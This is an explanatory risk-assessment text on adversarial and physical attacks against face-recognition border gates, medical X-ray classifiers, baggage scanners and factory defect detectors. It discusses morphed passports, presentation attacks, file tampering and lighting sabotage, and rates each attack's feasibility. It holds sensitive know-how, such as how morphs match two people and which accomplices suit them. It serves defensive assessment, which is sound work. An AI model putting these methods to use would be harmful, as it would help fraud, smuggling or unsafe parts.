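An automated border gate decides whether the person standing in it is the rightful holder of a passport. The traveller lays the passport on a reader, which checks the document's security features and copies the photograph from its chip. The issuing country signs the chip's contents digitally, so the gate can tell if anyone has changed the photograph since. A camera then takes several pictures of the traveller, and software may check that they show a live face rather than a mask or a screen. A face recognition model turns the live picture and the passport photograph into templates, lists of numbers describing a face, and calculates how similar the templates are. If the similarity is above a threshold, the gate opens. An officer usually watches several gates and deals with the travellers the gates reject.

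A passport gate compares the camera image with the passport photograph, so an attacker has two images to alter, whereas a road sign reader has only one. The attacker can alter the photograph months before going near the camera.

### Three attackers at the gate

| Attacker | Physical change | Point of entry | Easier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor with someone else's passport, who must match its owner | A mask, make-up or a picture held up to the camera | The gate's camera | Borrowing the passport of a relative or lookalike |
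| A wanted person, who must avoid a match with a watchlist | Make-up, a mask or patterned accessories | Any camera whose pictures software compares with the watchlist | Travelling under another name |
| Two people who want to share one passport | A morphed photograph, which blends both faces | The passport application | Finding a lookalike who will lend a passport |

In *NIST Symposium*, Grother, Ngan and Watson distinguish impersonation, where the attacker wants the highest similarity to someone, from evasion, where the attacker wants the lowest. A wanted person at a border gate needs both, because their face has to match the passport without matching the watchlist. Even a perfect disguise wouldn't help if the name in the passport is also on the list. Evasion is therefore a bigger concern for cameras that search crowds, and a wanted person who has to use a gate would do better as an impostor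 or with a shared passport.

### Error rates for strangers

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the model accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR.

The EU's new Entry/Exit System records the faces and fingerprints of visitors from outside the EU. According to Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, its central matching service must keep the FNMR below 1% at an FMR of 0.05%. However, EU rules don't specify how each country should set the threshold at its own border. Modern models can achieve much lower error rates. Grother and colleagues report that the FNMR of one developer's models fell from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023,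 at an FMR of one in a million.

At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.05%, an impostor with a random stranger's passport would get through about once in 2,000 attempts, but impostors don't choose passports at random. The FMR can differ by a factor of 1,000 between demographic groups, and two leading models gave a pair of close relatives a similarity score that fewer than one in a million pairs of strangers reach. An assessor who used the FMR as the impostor's chance of success would badly underestimate the risk from someone with a brother's passport, who needs no mask or knowledge of face recognition.

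### Masks, screens and make-up

A presentation attack shows the camera an object or an altered face in order to interfere with the system's decision. The standard for testing defences against it, ISO/IEC 30107-3, uses three error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector mistakes for genuine travellers.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine travellers that the detector mistakes for attacks.
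- The impostor attack presentation match rate (IAPMR) is the share of impersonation attempts that get past the whole system, including the face comparison.

Suppose a tester tries one type of mask 200 times. The detector misses it 30 times, and in 12 of those cases the face also matches the passport. The APCER is 15% and the IAPMR is 6%. The IAPMR is the relevant figure for an impostor, although it doesn't account for the officer.

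Testers should report these rates separately for each type of attack. If a detector misses 1% of attacks of eight types and 60% of a ninth, its average miss rate is only 7.6%, but an attacker who finds out will use the ninth. Grother and colleagues describe a NIST test in which none of 82 detection algorithms from 45 developers did well on all nine types of attack. Many were good at spotting printed photographs, screens and flexible silicone masks. NIST didn't disclose which types had high error rates. The test covered only software working on ordinary pictures and video, so a gate with a depth or infrared sensor needs its own test.

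In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterns on glasses frames that let the wearers evade face recognition or pass as someone else. In the main experiments, the researchers knew the model's internals, and the model classified each face as one of a fixed list of people. At a gate, the pattern would instead have to raise the wearer's similarity to one particular photograph above the threshold, and an officer can ask the traveller to take the glasses off.

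Documented attacks are cruder. Grother and colleagues cite a passenger who boarded a plane in Hong Kong disguised as an old man and arrived in Canada as a young asylum seeker. Prince, in *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, describes attacks on an Australian app that lets people apply for a visa from their own phones. Most were pictures on monitors or posters, sometimes with simple edits, and Prince rates these as trivial or simple. The few sophisticated ones used phone emulators and what looked like blended faces. Prince suspects that most of the cases came from travel agents submitting applications for absent customers. Applicants at home are unsupervised, so these cases are weak evidence of how often people try the same thing at a gate, but they do suggest which attacks to test first.

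### Two people with one passport

Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni first described the morphing attack in *The Magic Passport* (2014). An accomplice with a clean record applies for a passport using a photograph that blends the accomplice's face with the attacker's. The passport office issues a genuine passport, and both people can then use it. The digital signature does not protect against this attack because the issuing country signed the blended photograph.

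A little geometry explains why a face model accepts both people. Many models measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between two templates, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. If the two people's templates have similarity s, a template exactly halfway between them has this similarity to each:

similarity to the blend = √((1 + s) / 2)

For two people who look nothing alike, s is about 0 and the result is 0.71. A live picture never matches the original photograph perfectly, so suppose the attacker's live picture would score 0.85 against their own original. The attacker's similarity to the blend is then roughly 0.85 · 0.71 = 0.60. With a moderately similar accomplice, where s is 0.3, it rises to 0.69. The thresholds Apila tested for an FMR of 0.1% ranged from 0.49 to 0.64. Real morphs aren't exactly halfway between the two faces, but the calculation shows why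 an attacker would look for an accomplice of the same sex and a similar age. That choice also makes the photograph harder for a person to question.

Morphs have a criminal market, unlike computed patterns on road signs. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Busch, 2022) reports that police at Ljubljana airport found more than 40 cases in 12 months. Albanian citizens were travelling on Slovenian passports through Vienna and Warsaw to Canada. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022) reports that they paid between €15,000 and €30,000. Several passengers on one flight had already passed through automated gates when a Polish border guard caught one of them. The buyers needed money but no technical skill, so an assessor should rate the skill of the people selling the service.

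The choice of a Slovenian passport also matters, because the Entry/Exit System doesn't register EU citizens. It takes the fingerprints of visitors from outside the EU, so a second person using the same non-EU passport would probably fail the fingerprint comparison.

Border inspectors across Europe have found over 1,000 morphed passports, according to Science Norway, and nobody knows how many they missed. The cases are unevenly spread. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* describes a survey of 20 agencies from 19 countries, in which about half had never found a morph and the rest had found one to five. People rather than software made most of the discoveries.

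### How often a morph matches both people

ISO/IEC 20059, *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025), defines morphing attack potential as a measure of how well a class of morphs deceives one or more face recognition systems. A high value means a more dangerous attack, unlike a high total of attack-potential points in the automotive method.

The result is a table in which the entry in row r and column c is the percentage of morphs that match at least r live pictures of each person on at least c systems. Moving down the table shows whether a morph keeps working over repeated attempts, and moving right shows whether it would work at gates from different manufacturers.

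Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Arc2Morph* to test a new morphing method against three commercial systems whose thresholds were set for an FMR of 0.1%.

| Test | At least one system | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faces, one picture of each person | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Synthetic faces, one picture of each person | 97.6% | 86.5% | 63.6% |
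| Synthetic faces, all ten pictures of each person | 99.8% | 96.5% | 84.3% |

The third test should have been harder than the second, because the morph had to match ten pictures of each person instead of one. It was easier because the same image generator had made both the morphs and the ten pictures, as Di Domenico and colleagues acknowledge. The result is therefore poor evidence about real travellers.

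Averaging the three columns gives the chance that a morph works on one of the systems, picked at random. This is 99.4% for real faces and 82.6% for synthetic faces with one picture.

The team also used 612 live pictures of 60 volunteers, taken at working border gates, including some at Lisbon and Athens airports. The new morphs again beat those made with older methods. This test was closer to real conditions, but the morphs were still image files that no passport office had examined. ISO/IEC notes that such an evaluation of resistance "is not a security evaluation".

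The threshold makes a large difference, and a nominal FMR doesn't determine it. Apila set thresholds for a small face model using two collections of synthetic faces, separately and combined, then tested the model on 2,175 morphs of real people. All three thresholds below were meant to give an FMR of 0.1%.

| Faces used to set the threshold | Threshold | Genuine pairs rejected (studio portraits) | Morphs that matched both people |
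|---|---|---|---|
| FLUXSyn-ID | 0.492 | 0% | 73.4% |
| Both collections | 0.567 | 0% | 41.6% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.640 | 0.33% | 13.6% |

On real portraits, the lowest threshold gave a false match rate of 0.0007%, less than a hundredth of the intended rate, yet nearly three-quarters of the morphs still matched both people. Raising the threshold to 0.678 cut the share of morphs that matched both people to 5.1% and rejected only 0.9% of genuine portrait pairs. But on everyday photographs with varied light and expressions, the same threshold rejected 39% of genuine pairs. Pictures taken at a gate fall between the two, so a border agency has to measure this trade-off with its own cameras.

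One of Apila's figures needs checking before anyone relies on it. The paper reports that 2.5% of morphs matched both people at a threshold of 0.630, but 13.6% did at 0.640. With the same model and morphs, raising the threshold can't increase the share that match.

### Detecting morphs

Single-image detectors check the submitted photograph for traces of blending. Differential detectors compare it with a trusted live picture, which is available at a border gate but often not at a passport office. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) reports that single-image detectors often do very poorly on morphs made with a method that is new to them, while differential detectors are more consistent.

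NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing evaluation last updated in January 2026, ranks detectors by the share of morphs they miss when they wrongly flag 0.3% of genuine photographs. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports a later figure at a looser limit, with one of the leading differential detectors catching about 72% of morphs when it wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs.

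As with the altered mammograms, most alarms would be false. If one traveller in 10,000 had a morphed passport, the detector would stop about 140 honest people for each morph it caught. Ngan therefore suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

Leading face recognition models reject far fewer genuine travellers than they did seven years ago, but NIST has seen little or no improvement in their resistance to morphs. A model tolerant enough to recognise someone after ten years of ageing will probably also match that person to a morph of their face and someone else's.

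People also struggle to detect morphs. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes a study presented by David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde, in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of equal blends as a match for the fraudster. Explaining morphs to them improved this by only 10%, and other studies found that people who check faces for a living do no better than the public. Robertson recommends choosing officers who are naturally good at recognising unfamiliar faces.

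### Rating the shared passport

For the attack to succeed, the passport office has to accept the altered photograph (probability A), the gate has to match it to the attacker (G), and the officer must not intervene (O):

probability of crossing = A · G · O

Robertson's observers provide a stand-in value of 0.67 for A, although they were judging the fraudster and a passport office sees the accomplice. The test on synthetic faces gives a G of 0.83. For O, suppose the officer looks closely at one in 20 travellers the gate accepts and spots a third of the morphs among them. O is then 1 − 0.05/3, or about 0.98, and multiplying the three values gives 0.67 · 0.83 · 0.98 = 0.54.

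This leaves out what happens after a rejection. A traveller whom the gate turns away goes to an officer at a desk, who may let the person through. If D is the probability of that, the full calculation is:

probability of crossing = A · (G · O + (1 − G) · D)

If the officer is no better than the untrained observers, D is 0.67 and the probability rises to 0.62. The table compares four possible improvements. For live enrolment, where staff photograph the applicant in person, it assumes that one altered photograph in 100 still gets through, for example with the help of a corrupt official.

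| Change | Three links only | Including the desk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| A face model that morphs fool half as often | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| A morph detector at the gate that catches 72% | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| An officer who compares every traveller with the passport | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Live enrolment | 0.008 | 0.009 |

The application stage affects the total risk most. Better software at the gate reduces the risk little because it mostly sends the attacker to a person who is easy to fool. The detector becomes much more useful if its alarm leads to a different kind of check. Some passports contain fingerprints, which the accomplice normally had to give in person, so the attacker's won't match. If such checks reduced D to 0.05, the detector would bring the total down to 0.18. Live enrolment would still reduce the total further unless about one in five altered photographs got past it.

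The application also matters more because it happens only once. Once the passport office issues the passport, the attacker's chance of success at each crossing is about 0.93 in this example while the passport is valid. The crossings aren't independent, since a morph that matches well at one gate will probably match well at the next.

Feasibility is high on the attack-potential scale because the work takes days and the software is easy to get. The automotive impact levels don't fit a border well, so the agency has to decide how serious an undetected entry is. If it chooses "major", the risk is 4 out of 5 in the standard's example matrix. Live enrolment makes access to the photograph much harder, which would probably lower feasibility to medium or low and the risk to 3 or 2.

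A test on the face model alone provides only G, and that value may be wrong for the gate. Apila's experiments leave out the sensor, the quality checks and the other stages of the decision. Gates also take several pictures, and manufacturers differ in how they choose between them. A gate that accepts the best match gives the attacker more chances than a test with a single picture. Most importantly, the same value of G leads to a probability of 0.62 or 0.009, depending on how the issuing country takes its photographs.

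The operator of the gate usually has no control over how passport photographs are taken. Grother and colleagues list Norway and Sweden as countries that already photograph applicants in person, with Germany following in 2025. ICAO (2025), the UN's civil aviation agency, recommends replacing printed photographs with supervised digital capture. But an attacker can look for an accomplice in a country that still accepts prints. Ngan and Grother suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries with attended live enrolment, to reduce false alarms. The gate would also have to check the date of issue, because a passport issued just before a country switched to live enrolment could carry a morph for another ten years.

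## Assessing X-ray classifiers and factory defect detectors

Hospital X-ray rooms, baggage scanners and factory inspection stations control how the picture is taken much more tightly than a border gate, where the traveller chooses how to stand and what to wear. The object goes in a set place, and the lamp or X-ray tube gives much the same exposure every time. *An Integrated and Robust Vision System* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a station for checking screw threads. A motor moves each part along a fixed line, LEDs light it evenly, and a small computer triggers the camera.

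Controlled imaging conditions make some attacks easier. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attack on a medical image doesn't have to keep working despite changes in light and position, as a pattern on a road sign does. But staff who see the same view thousands of times may notice anything new, and software can compare the view with a reference picture.

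The attackers are different too. Most people who can reach these images, such as radiographers, billing clerks and maintenance engineers, have a legitimate reason for their access. Others never touch the equipment but supply the object it examines, such as a passenger who packs a bag or a supplier who makes a part. Access therefore adds few points on the attack-potential scale.

### Money as a motive in hospitals

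*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, makes the best-known case for taking these attacks seriously in medicine. It argued that motives for such attacks already existed in US health care. Insurers approve or reject billions of claims a year, and some clinics routinely bill for more expensive services than they provided. The article described medical fraud as a $250 billion industry.

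It also predicted how fraud might develop. Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a classifier labels it malignant. A dishonest clinic first submits pictures of other patients' moles. The insurer starts checking that each picture belongs to the right patient, so the clinic makes invisible changes to the right patient's picture instead. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no such attack in health care, although cruder manipulation of billing codes was common. The prediction concerns insurers who rely on image classifiers, so an assessor should first find out whether any payment depends on the hospital's software.

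In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) replied that adversarial examples look a lot like the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes, and that the article's recommendations might do more harm than good. In one of the article's own examples, which supports this view, a doctor who is certain that a patient needs a strong painkiller words the record so that an insurer's risk model will approve it. Similarly, a radiographer might retake an X-ray from another angle because the software keeps missing an obvious fracture. This deliberately changes the input, but it isn't an adversarial perturbation because it makes the output correct. A control that blocked every unusual image would block these retakes as well as fraudulent images.

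### Altering the file or the exposure

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues attacked a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It was 94.9% accurate on unaltered images.

| Change to the image | Accuracy if the attacker has the model | Accuracy if the attacker has a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise over the whole image | 0% | 15.1% |
| Computed patch | 0% | 9.7% |

A patch cut from a real X-ray hardly affected accuracy, leaving it at 92.1%, so the computed pattern caused the damage. The substitute model had the same design as the target model, which favours the attacker, but the team argued that most medical classifiers use one of a few common designs.

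All of these were edits to image files. To add noise, an attacker has to alter each image after the scanner makes it and before the classifier reads it. A patch works on any image, so the team suggested that an attacker could introduce it before capture, for example by sticking it to the lens of an eye camera. A hospital can normally detect later edits by storing a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if any pixel changes. The hash would not reveal a patch on the lens, because the patch would already be in the image when the hospital calculated the hash.

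An X-ray machine has no lens to put a sticker on, and printed ink barely shows up in an X-ray. The brightness of each point depends on how much of the beam gets through:

I = I₀ · e^(−μx)

Here I₀ is the beam's strength before it meets the material, I is its strength afterwards, x is the material's thickness and μ is how strongly the material absorbs X-rays. For soft tissue, μ is roughly 0.2 per centimetre. A sheet of paper 0.1 mm thick with the same μ would remove only 0.2% of the beam.

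A visible pattern would need to be made of metal or something similarly dense, and it would have to be large to match the digital test. The patches had a scaling factor of 0.4, and if that refers to width, they covered up to 16% of the image. On a chest X-ray 40 cm wide, the metal shape would be 16 cm across, and most radiographers would surely remove it and repeat the exposure. A computed physical attack on a hospital X-ray therefore seems implausible wherever a person positions the patient or looks at the picture. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) lists an evaluation of physical attacks on classifiers of COVID cases, but most of the evidence in medicine is digital.

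Deliberately blurring or underexposing an X-ray is a more realistic physical attack. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) measured how often a model gives the right answer when an image changes at random. One common model was right 90.7% of the time on clear images, but only 40.2% under simulated motion blur and 62.8% under one of two brightness changes. The images were slides of bowel tissue, so the figures may differ for X-rays. A technician who spoils an image this way can call it an accident, but can't choose which wrong answer the software will give. A radiologist can also see that the image is poor and ask for another.

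### Recent tests on medical images

Newer digital attacks are harder for people to see. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to redraw X-rays so that the classifier's answer would change. The effect was measured by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. For classifiers that detect a single condition, the attack reduced AUROC to between 0.39 and 0.56, while clinicians' reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images.

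An assessor needs to know what share of the altered images the classifier got wrong, and an AUROC of 0.5 doesn't mean that share was half. If every attack had pushed the score to the wrong side of the decision threshold, all the healthy images would have scored higher than all the diseased ones, and AUROC would have been 0. The classifier must therefore still have got many of the altered images right.

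For classifiers that look for many diseases, clinicians read only 73.8% of the redrawn images the same way as the originals. The rest may show something different, in which case the software isn't wrong to report it. Similarly, the mammograms altered by Zhou and colleagues misled radiologists as well as software.

Much smaller changes can also reduce accuracy. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites tests in which perturbations of 0.004, about one brightness step out of 255, cut accuracy to 25.6% for CT scans, 23.9% for mammograms and 6.4% for MRI. However, *LatAtk* cites work showing that software can detect altered medical images relatively easily, because the changes spread far outside the diseased area. These results all come from edited files, so they matter to a hospital only if someone can gain access to its image files.

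### From a wrong label to a patient

The harm from an attack depends on how the hospital uses the software's output. *Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiography* describes the usual arrangement, in which the software gives probabilities for certain diseases, sometimes with their locations, and a clinician considers these during or after their own reading of the X-ray. Other hospitals might use the software to set the order in which X-rays are read, or act on its output without a clinician's review.

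| Use of the software | Missed collapsed lung | False finding of disease |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist reads every image with the software's answer | The radiologist usually sees the collapse, unless the answer sways them | The radiologist dismisses it, perhaps after another scan |
| The software sorts the queue | The patient waits while the lung gets worse | A healthy patient goes first and others wait |
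| The software decides alone | The patient goes home untreated | The patient has a scan, biopsy or operation for nothing |

Suppose the software is wrong on 85% of altered X-rays, as it was in 2018 with noise from a substitute model. If it decides alone, every one of those errors becomes a wrong decision. If a radiologist reads every image and accepts the software's wrong answer one time in ten, 8.5% of the altered X-rays lead to a wrong decision. The one-in-ten rate is a guess that a hospital would have to replace with its own measurement. Most clinicians in the study by Pal and colleagues read the pictures correctly on their own, but clinicians might do worse when they also see a confident wrong answer from the software.

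The order of the queue matters even though a radiologist still reads every image. A delay of some hours may be fatal for a patient with a collapsed lung, though it makes little difference for one with a slow-growing tumour.

### A rating for a hospital

A clinic employee might want the software to report disease in healthy patients so that the clinic can bill for further procedures. One such procedure, a needle biopsy of the lung, can cause a collapsed lung, so "major" is a reasonable impact level. The points below are rough judgements on the automotive scale, listed in the order time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment.

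| Attack | Points | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal pattern in the X-ray beam | 17 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 34 | Very low | 1 |
| Noise added to the stored file | 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 11 | High | 4 |
| Signs of disease added to the stored file | 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 8 | High | 4 |
| Another patient's X-ray filed under this patient's name | 0 + 0 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 | High | 4 |

Swapping a patient's X-ray for someone else's is the easiest attack, but it is detectable. Finlayson and colleagues note that X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software can compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones. Adversarial noise would pass that check because it doesn't change the anatomy shown in the image.

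Image generators now offer another way past the identity check. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray while keeping the patient's anatomy, built to test whether classifiers rely on misleading clues. Readers judged 93% of the results realistic. A fraudster with such a tool could pass the check and also fool the radiologist, who would not be convinced by noise alone. Someone who can edit the file would therefore do better to add the disease than to compute noise.

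The rating would stay at 4 even if the hospital bought a classifier that resisted every kind of noise, because two other attacks would still have a risk of 4. The rating depends mainly on who can change a stored image undetected.

### Knives in baggage

The most detailed physical evidence on X-ray images comes from baggage scanners. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested whether specially shaped metal objects in a bag could stop software from recognising a knife or scissors nearby. They designed the shapes using a substitute detector, printed them in metal, and put the bags through a commercial scanner of a type common at stations and airports. They ran 80 of the resulting images through research detectors.

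The score in the table is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses items, mislabels them or reports items that aren't there.

| Position of the metal objects | DOAM detector | Faster R-CNN detector |
|---|---|---|
| No objects | 91.4 | 95.4 |
| Position chosen by computer | 33.2 | 24.7 |
| The same, slightly shifted or turned | 51.0 | 57.4 |
| Random | 76.2 | 75.6 |

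The contents of a bag move about, so the lower rows are probably closer to what an attacker could expect. Part of the drop in those rows may come from added clutter rather than the special shapes. In the digital tests, ordinary metal objects with no computed shape lowered the four detectors' scores by 6 to 12 points. The physical test did not include this comparison, but its scores fell by 15 and 20 points with random placement, so clutter might account for about half of the drop.

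The score also counts errors that wouldn't help a smuggler. If the software labels a folding knife as a utility knife, the score falls, but the operator still stops the bag. Liu and colleagues redesigned the attack to hide items from the software, and tested this version only digitally. The score fell less, to 38.8 instead of 23.1, but the number of missed items rose from 1,274 to 1,632. An assessor who compared only the scores would misjudge which attack is more dangerous.

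The team used a commercial scanner but tested their own detection models, because they couldn't use the scanner's software, which is a trade secret. The paper describes this as a successful attack on a commercial inspection system. No one appears to have published a physical test against an airport's own software since then.

Software isn't the only check, either. For an item to get through, the software must miss it, the operator looking at the image must miss it, and no secondary screening, such as a hand search, may find it:

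probability of getting through = software misses · operator misses · no search finds it

Suppose the attack raises the software's miss rate from 10% to 60%, the operator misses 20% of such items, and random searches find one in ten of the rest. The probability that the item gets through rises from 0.1 · 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.018 to 0.6 · 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.108. If operators have come to rely on the software and miss half of what it doesn't mark, the second figure becomes 0.27. If no operator looks at bags that the software clears, it becomes 0.54. But an odd piece of metal might make an operator more likely to open the bag. Liu and colleagues write that an attacker would still find it hard to get past human inspectors, and they advised an airport to keep employing inspectors.

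The attack also has to work the first time, because an attacker can't test it by repeatedly carrying a knife through a checkpoint. Someone with an accomplice who works beyond the checkpoint doesn't need to fool the classifier.

### Three attackers in a factory

Many factory systems are anomaly detectors. They learn from pictures of good parts, score how unusual each new part looks, and reject any part that scores above a threshold. Other systems learn from labelled pictures of particular defects.

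| Attacker | Goal | What they can change | Easier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Get faulty parts accepted | The surface of the part | Label the batch as already inspected |
| Insider | Get faulty parts accepted, or good ones rejected | Image files, settings, training data, lights | Move parts between the reject bin and the good bin |
| Saboteur | Get good parts rejected | Lighting or lens, during a short visit | Damage the parts or the machine |

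If a customer sends rejected parts back, the supplier learns from each delivery which flaws the detector finds, without having to go near the camera. Someone attacking road signs doesn't have this advantage.

An anomaly detector may reject a part that carries a computed pattern because the pattern is unusual. Hiding a defect from this type of detector should therefore be harder than causing a false rejection, at least with changes to the surface, although nobody seems to have tested this on a production line. A supplier who fills and polishes a crack avoids adding an unusual pattern and makes the part look normal.

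### Attacks on the image file

Digital attacks can defeat factory defect detectors. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) used full knowledge of each detector to alter product images by up to 8 brightness steps. On the standard MVTec AD test set, the AUROC of PatchCore, a popular detector, fell from 99.1% to 3.9%, and six other leading detectors fell to between 0% and 13.7%.

These figures don't give the chance that a faulty part passes, because the attack raised the scores of good parts and lowered those of faulty ones. Suppose good parts score 0.2, faulty parts score 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. An attack that moves each score by 0.5 in the wrong direction puts good parts at 0.7 and faulty ones at 0.3, so AUROC is 0%. A supplier would alter only the faulty parts, which would then score 0.3 while the good ones stayed at 0.2. AUROC would still be 100%, but every faulty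 part would be below the threshold and pass. The assessor should ask for the share of faulty parts that end up below the threshold.

*Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives separate results for four defects in steel. At the strongest setting, the detection score for crazing, a network of fine cracks, fell from 0.81 to 0.59, while the score for scratches fell only from 0.88 to 0.78. An average over all defects would hide this difference, which matters because a crack is usually more dangerous than a scratch.

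The same team tested an attack that uses the transparency layer in some image files. A person viewing the file sees a screw thread, but software that ignores the transparency layer processes an image of a cat. A camera doesn't record transparency, so somebody has to put the prepared file into the system. An insider who can do that could insert a picture of a good part instead.

An insider could also poison the training data. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) calls this the most concerning security risk machine learning brings to the industry. Poisoning could affect every part the retrained model inspects, whereas an edited file affects only one.

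### Lighting and lens

The evidence on lighting comes from physical changes, but the studies covered ordinary variation with no attacker. The newer test set MVTec AD 2 shows the same objects under normal light, too little light, too much light and extra lamps. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that one detector's score for locating defects fell by 51.1% when the lighting was mixed. In *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026), underexposure made two versions of another detector less accurate, while overexposure changed little. One lighting change lowered the first version's scores by 5.1 points for recognising defective objects and 4.3 points for locating the defects. The second version's scores fell by 1.7 and 9.3 points respectively, so a factory has to test the function it uses.

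Poor lighting can also make good parts look faulty. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025) found that one detector tended to mark the whole object or background as a defect when brightness or contrast changed. Those changes were simulated, and *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) cites a warning that resistance to simulated changes may not carry over to real ones.

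A saboteur could realistically attack a defect detector by dimming a lamp, which takes no knowledge of the model. If a line makes 10,000 parts a day and false rejections rise from 1% to 20%, it loses 1,900 more good parts a day. Someone would soon investigate such an obvious change. The danger is that a manager under pressure to keep the line running raises the rejection threshold, which also lets real defects pass.

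Tampering with the lens is harder to judge. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) argues that a routine inspection would expose a printed sticker on a lens, but a small scratch could pass for normal wear. The experiments tested software that estimates distance, so they don't show what a scratch would do to a defect detector. At a fixed station, the scratch would affect the same area of every picture, and a daily test with a known good part might reveal it.

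### The same missed crack in different products

*Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025) says that missed defects range from minor imperfections to structural problems that can injure people. Fu and colleagues warn that even tiny defects in threaded parts can cause loosening, leaks or a catastrophic breakdown. The detector may make the same error in all these cases, even though the consequences differ.

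The consequences of missing a cracked bolt depend on later tests and on what the bolt holds. If the factory pulls every bolt to its rated load after inspection, the cracked bolt breaks in the test. Without that test, a cracked bolt that holds a plastic cover lets the cover rattle. If the bolt holds a brake caliper, the part that squeezes the brake pads, the driver may lose braking on that wheel. An attacker who hides the crack by filling and polishing it needs the same effort in every case, so feasibility is equally high. On the automotive matrix, the risk is 1 for the cover, where the impact is negligible, and 5 for the brake.

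A supplier sends 10,000 brake bolts, and 50 of them are cracked. The detector normally misses 2% of cracked bolts, so one gets through. If polishing raises the miss rate to 60%, 30 get through. The detector then rejects 20 bolts instead of 49, so the supplier's quality appears to have improved.

Testing a sample of accepted bolts to destruction gives the factory another chance to catch the defect. If it tests one bolt in 100, the probability of finding at least one of the 30 is about 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%. If it tests one in ten, the probability is 96%. A single broken bolt is enough to hold back the whole batch. *ISP-AD* (2025) confirms that manual inspection is also still part of quality control. But *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that inspectors get tired and lose concentration, and they may also miss a polished crack.

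### A rating for a factory

This rating applies to the brake bolts when no later test would find the crack, so the impact is severe. The points are in the same order as for the hospital.

| Attack | Attacker | Points | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed pattern on the bolt | Supplier | 17 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 4 = 30 | Very low | 2 |
| Filling and polishing the crack | Supplier | 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4 | High | 5 |
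| False label saying the batch has passed inspection | Supplier | 0 + 0 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 | High | 5 |
| Computed changes to the image file | Insider | 4 + 3 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 18 | Medium | 4 |
| Picture of a good bolt in place of the real one | Insider | 0 + 3 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Cracked bolt moved from the reject bin to the good bin | Insider | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | High | 5 |

The saboteur's dimmed lamp needs its own rating because it causes a different harm. Its feasibility is high, but if it only wastes good bolts, the safety impact is negligible and the risk is 1. The factory might still rate the financial impact as major, which would give a risk of 4.

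For both the supplier and the insider, the highest risk comes from handling parts and labels, without attacking the model. The computed pattern is rated low mainly because no published method works on real parts, so the supplier would have to develop one. If someone published a reliable method, the time needed might fall to a month and the skill required to "proficient". The total would then drop to 4 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 4 = 14, feasibility would become medium and the risk would rise from 2 to 4.

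## Reducing the risk and rating it again

Once a carmaker has a risk value for each threat scenario, it has to decide how to handle each risk. ISO/SAE 21434 allows four options.

- Avoid the risk by removing whatever creates it. For example, the carmaker could stop letting camera readings change the car's speed.
- Reduce it with a control, such as a map check.
- Share it, usually through insurance or a contract with a supplier. This moves some of the cost of a crash to someone else, but the crash is just as likely.
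- Retain it, which means accepting the risk as it is.

A company has to write down why it shares a risk, or why it retains one because of an assumption. Breier and Hou explain that this record is called a cybersecurity claim and the company may monitor it. A carmaker might retain the custom patch's risk of 3 because no outsider has its model. If the model leaks, the claim becomes false and the carmaker has to decide again.

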